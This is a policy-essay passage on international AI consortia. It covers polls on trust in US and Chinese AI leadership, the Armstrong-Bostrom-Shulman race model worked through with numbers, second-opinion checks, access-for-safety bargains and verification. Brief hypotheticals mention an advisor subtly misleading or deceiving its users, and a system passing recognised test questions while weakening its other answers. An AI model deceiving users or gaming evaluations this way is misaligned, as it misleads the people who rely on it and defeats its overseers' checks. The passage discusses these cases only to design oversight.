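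Opinion has since moved against the United States. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that most people surveyed in 2025 viewed the United States more favourably than China, but that this was no longer true in 2026. Its interviews ended on 13 May, a month before the two Claude models were cut off, so the cut-off can't have caused the shift. The shift has not necessarily helped China. *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a survey in which trust in both countries' leadership fell.

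Pew asked about AI regulation again between February and June 2026, this time in 37 countries. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that China was more trusted than the United States or the European Union in places including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI in Pew's latest survey* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, counts 12 such countries and regions, about a third of those surveyed. A Chinese-led advisor would therefore start with an advantage in parts of Asia but not everywhere.

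People may also think an advisor is very capable and still not believe it. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a poll by the consultancy Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, but China was not the most trusted.

None of these polls asked about an advisor, and many respondents knew little about AI. Only 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about it in 2025. Poushter and colleagues found that trust in a country to regulate AI closely followed people's general opinion of that country, so a Kenyan who said she trusted China may have been thinking of roads rather than AI. Pew didn't include the UN in its AI questions, so the results can't show whether Kenyans would rather have the UN in charge than Washington or Beijing.

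## Effects of a rival consortium on the advisor's safety

Opinion polls can't show whether an advisor is safe, because a Kenyan who trusts China to regulate AI might be wrong about a Chinese-led advisor, just as an American might be wrong about a Western one. According to the argument against exclusion, a strong rival would make the Western advisor itself more dangerous, because its owners would hurry to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a small model of how this could happen, and much of the later work on AI races starts from it.

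### How a race reduces safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. If that level is 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%.

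A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team builds a successful AI, the losers get 1 minus their enmity, which measures how much they mind the other team winning. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level *s*. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s − lead*, and winning would then be worth about that much to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *(1 − enmity) × s*. It therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

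*(1 − enmity) × s ≥ s − lead*, which is the same as *s ≤ lead ÷ enmity*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reach the same result, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it from the 2016 journal version of the model.

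With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower could win by dropping its own safety to 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because it expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from losing. If the leader tried 0.7, the follower could win with safety of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.35 it would get by losing, so the leader would have to cut its safety again.

| Leader's safety | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
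|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Lead of 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Halving the lead halves safety, and so does doubling enmity. The numbers illustrate incentives and don't estimate the danger of any real system.

### What exclusion would change

If exclusion both raised enmity to 1 and halved the lead, safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.15.

Excluded countries would very plausibly feel more hostile. A country outside the consortium, such as Zambia, would lose little from a Western victory if everyone could use the West's advisor, but it would gain almost nothing if the owners kept the advisor to themselves.

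But in the two-team result, only the follower's enmity matters, because the follower decides whether to cut corners. The follower here would be China, or whoever else had the chips and engineers, not Zambia. Shutting Zambia out gives China little new reason to fear a Western victory. It would matter more if Zambia had a say in the rival's safety decisions. Suppose China's enmity is 0.5, the excluded members' enmity is 1, and those members have a fifth of the influence over those decisions. The rival's enmity is then 0.6, and with a lead of 0.3 the Western owners' safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5. It would fall to 0.3 only if the excluded members made all the decisions.

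Developing states could also shrink the lead by strengthening the rival, though probably not by much. All the countries outside the United States and China together have only a tenth of the computing power in the largest known AI machines. China already refines most of the world's rare earths. More electricity would help little while good chips are scarce, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's home-made chips are probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Texts in Amharic or Quechua would make a rival's advisor more useful to speakers of those languages but wouldn't bring it much closer to the frontier. Customers would help more, since their fees help fund the next model, but the poorest countries can't spend much.

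Countries that join a rival consortium could probably help it most by providing sites for data centres. A Chinese company that can't buy the best chips at home may be able to rent them in Malaysia, and the American restrictions of November 2026 were partly meant to stop this. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had advised the US government to keep developing secure data centres with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook America in computing power. This concern applies only to the handful of countries with enough money, land and electricity. Togo would not shorten the Western lead by joining a rival, though Indonesia might shorten it slightly.

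A small change in the lead also affects the leader's safety only in a close race. At enmity 0.5, a drop in the lead from 0.8 to 0.7 has no effect, because the leader can maintain complete safety either way. A drop from 0.2 to 0.1 would cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.2.

The AI race with China is already under way without the developing countries. *Bessent*, an Associated Press report (Sedensky, 2026), notes that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because a slowdown would help China catch up. Giving Zambia access to the advisor would not remove that reason for resisting a slowdown.

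Exclusion could do more damage if it led to a third serious developer, such as the pool of computing power that a German member of the European Parliament proposed after the June cut-off. Rich allies who felt shut out might start such a project, though the poorest countries could not. When each team's capability in the model is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 75% with three. At enmity 0.5, the chances are 42% and 53%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

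### Weak points of the model

The model's biggest weakness for this purpose is that it has a single winner. If Shanghai opened an advisor six months after the Western one, the new advisor could still answer questions about cassava disease, and its owners would still have customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which two teams that both follow safety precautions finish together and split the prize. Coming second matters less when the prize can be shared, so the owners would have less reason to skip safety precautions. The single-winner model fits better if the first advisor could quickly help its owners build something much stronger.

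The result for two teams is also the safest one their incentives allow. If the follower were committed to taking no precautions, the leader could win only by choosing a safety no higher than its lead. A lead of 0.3 would then give a safety of only 0.3, even at enmity 0.5. A rival with a reputation for recklessness could therefore do more harm than we would expect from its capability.

Real developers can also slow down together, which the model does not allow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses firms that can pause while safety research catches up. When the hazard is low, they race. When it is high, only pausing can last. In between, either pattern can last, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pausing more likely, but even very fast research doesn't rule out a race.

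It is less clear whether rivals should know each other's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance is safer. With two teams at enmity 1 and the same random capabilities, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capabilities, and 67% if both know everything. Yet *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. The findings are compatible, because developers that can't agree to slow down may use what they know to race, while developers that want to slow down together need to see that the other has done so.

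There is a little experimental evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed 338 people who played a repeated race in pairs. In each round, a player could move 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but added to the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Both preregistered predictions failed. Players took unsafe steps about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

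The most reliable predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent just before it. Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, but the evidence was weaker and depended on the method of analysis. Both findings came from exploratory analysis, and the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster with a superhuman AI could hit everyone. Still, the copying fits the claim in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If that claim is right, the Western owners' haste could be more dangerous than Indonesia's choice of consortium.

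### A second advisor as a check

A rival could also make the Western advisor safer by helping users catch its mistakes. A finance ministry that got different answers from the two systems might not be able to tell which was wrong, but it would know to wait before acting on either.

The benefit of a second opinion depends on how different the two systems are. Suppose each gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 difficult questions. If their faults are unrelated, both fail on the same question only once in 10,000. If half of each system's faults come from a shared source, such as the same training texts, both fail about once in 200, and a second opinion fails to catch half the dangerous answers. Developers who copy each other's methods in a race would make shared faults more likely.

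Many of the most useful testers would be states with accounts at both consortia. Kazakhstan, for example, could compare the two sets of answers and publish the differences, but a ban on joining the rival would prevent this. The rival's own researchers would also have a motive to look for faults, since finding them could embarrass the Western owners. Thorough testing would require close access to the advisor, though, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies the risks of such cooperation: it could advance the other side's capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

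Even two companies in the same city have found this difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

A single consortium could get some of the same benefit by paying two separate teams to build two advisors. This would avoid a race between hostile owners, but the consortium's managers could hide a fault that both teams had found, while a rival would have no reason to keep it secret.

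### The risks of a wider membership

Admitting more states to one consortium might prevent a rival from forming, but it would also make leaks more likely. If each member has a 1% chance a year of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 9% with nine members and about 32% with 38, the number that have signed the WAICO agreement.

This is a much stronger argument against sharing secrets with everyone than against giving everyone accounts. A health ministry in Lusaka can ask about malaria without seeing the model's weights or the layout of its data centre. The *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposal makes a similar distinction for staff. It would admit researchers from many countries, but only after checking their expertise, conflicts of interest and security risk.

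Officials with accounts could misuse the advisor by reselling access or by asking for help with a weapon under the cover of a civilian project. The owners can log questions and limit what the advisor discusses, so they would have a fair chance of noticing. They could also refuse questions about building better AI. Otherwise, a member of both consortia could use the Western advisor to help the rival catch up.

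More votes could also slow an urgent decision. Suppose engineers find on a Friday that the advisor has been subtly misleading its users. A board that needs 26 members present, as WAICO's would if every signatory ratified, might not meet before Monday. The consortium could let any three members suspend the advisor and require a majority to restart it. Members might abuse this power, perhaps during a trade dispute, but suspending the advisor unnecessarily is usually less dangerous than suspending it too late.

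A large board would be more useful for deciding whether to release a new version. Its slowness would protect users, because the owners would have to persuade states that cared less about beating China. MacAskill's plan gets some of this caution by requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to a release, but all nine founders are rich countries.

### Access in exchange for safety duties

The owners could also offer access in exchange for safer behaviour. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a similar bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country joined, but many have since complained that the nuclear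 powers have not properly kept their side of the bargain.

Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on AI law and policy who once worked at OpenAI, adapted the idea to AI. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), he proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and keeping high-risk systems away from states that refuse to join. The allies could enforce this because they control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to take the lead in deciding what the benefits should be, which might include cheap access to models, a reserved amount of computing power, or cash.

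The exchange works best with countries that have something dangerous to give up. The Emirates could promise not to host an unlicensed training run. Zambia could promise the same, but the owners would gain little because it has no large data centre. A consortium that gave access only for valuable concessions would therefore reject the poorest states, much as a grouping based on minerals does. The nuclear treaty asked the same promise of every state without nuclear weapons, however poor, so that none of them became a convenient place to build the weapons. The same concern is a good reason to offer Zambia the deal now, before anyone builds a data centre there.

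*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) explains how access could also weaken the incentive to race. A state that expects a share of the benefits has less to lose if someone else wins, which in Armstrong and colleagues' terms means lower enmity. It may therefore do better by cutting its own AI spending than by entering a risky race.

Bova and colleagues calculate how large the effect is when developers pledge part of the winner's gains to good causes. Suppose two developers have enmity 1 and both pledge half. If each regards the donated half as only 20% as bad as a disaster, they behave as if their enmity were about 0.56. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.54.

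But Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing some technologies would narrow the gap between leader and follower and could tempt the follower into a race it would otherwise have avoided. The smaller lead would offset some or all of the safety gained from lower enmity. If sharing cut enmity from 1 to 0.5 and the lead from 0.3 to 0.2, safety would still rise from 0.3 to 0.4. If the lead fell to 0.15 instead, safety would stay at 0.3. Answers about crops and hospitals should therefore be much safer to share than weights or training methods.

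A rival would weaken this exchange by offering access without the duties. O'Keefe already expected his plan to compete with less demanding Chinese offers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a harsher response, in which states that meet safety standards must restrict their trade in AI products with states that don't. This would penalize states that refuse the standards, but it would also exclude states that are unable to meet them. A country that failed to meet them because it had no trained inspectors would have good reason to join the rival.

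### Why the promise has to be believed

A promise of access lowers enmity only to the extent that the follower believes it. Suppose the follower has enmity 1, and guaranteed access to the leader's advisor would lower it to 0.5. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety would rise from 0.3 to 0.6. If the follower thinks there is only an even chance that the leader will keep the promise, the follower's enmity falls to 0.75 and the leader's safety rises by only a third as much, to 0.4.

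Washington would have trouble making such a promise after the cut-off of June 2026. Breaking a promise could also leave poor countries worse off than if they had never received one. Dennis and colleagues point out that a state that had planned around the benefits would be more vulnerable when they stopped. If Zambia had let its statisticians go because the advisor did their work better, it could not replace them quickly.

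The owners could make the promise more believable by giving members something they can keep, such as chips or the weights of an older model. O'Keefe warns that a state could then break its safety duties and keep the shared assets. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Assets that Zambia could keep would reassure it but worry the owners, and no form of access fully satisfies both. A compromise might be a hosted advisor with a year's notice before any cut-off, plus money held by a neutral bank and payable to the member if the owners broke the promise.

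Each side would also have to check on the other.

| Promise | Who would want to check it | How they might do so |
|---|---|---|
| Members train no dangerous models | Owners | Count chips, monitor electricity use, visit data centres |
| Members don't pass their access to others | Owners | Compare usage with what a ministry should need |
| Access continues | Members | Notice periods and money held in advance |
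| Members get the same advisor as the owners | Members | Ask identical questions from Lusaka and London |

An owner that recognised the test questions could pass the last check by answering them honestly while weakening its answers to other questions. Inspectors would therefore need to see which version of the model the servers were running.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical tools for such checks are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines how to combine methods so that one covers another's weaknesses. These include searching for hidden flaws in chips, accounting for how computing power was used, and protecting whistleblowers from their own governments. A poor country could not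 do much of this alone. Zambia would probably need an AI equivalent of the IAEA to inspect the advisor on its behalf, and the advisor's owners would need the same body to inspect Zambia.

### Rules between two consortia

Two rival consortia could still reduce the danger by agreeing on common safety rules. They would have to define which capabilities were too dangerous to release, accept the same tests, and report serious accidents quickly. They would also need ways to check on each other and to respond to cheating without ending the agreement. Otherwise, each would fear that its restraint was helping the other win. Two consortia might find this easier than dozens of separate states would, because each could take responsibility for its own members.

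No such rules exist between the United States and China, although the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy write in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that a summit in Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments announced a new dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The talks would begin work on a common test, since Bessent said in November that they would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

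If an advisor had been deceiving its users, an alert through the incident channel would let the other side check its own system for the same fault. But a week after Bessent spoke, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue, due in November, took place.

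The politics are not very encouraging. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would make matters worse by encouraging secrecy and making it harder for the two countries to cooperate on essential safety research.

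According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed at the same meeting that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This is the closest thing to a shared rule, but it would hardly restrict an advisor, which by definition leaves the decision to someone else. A general could comply by approving the advisor's entire list of targets without reading it.
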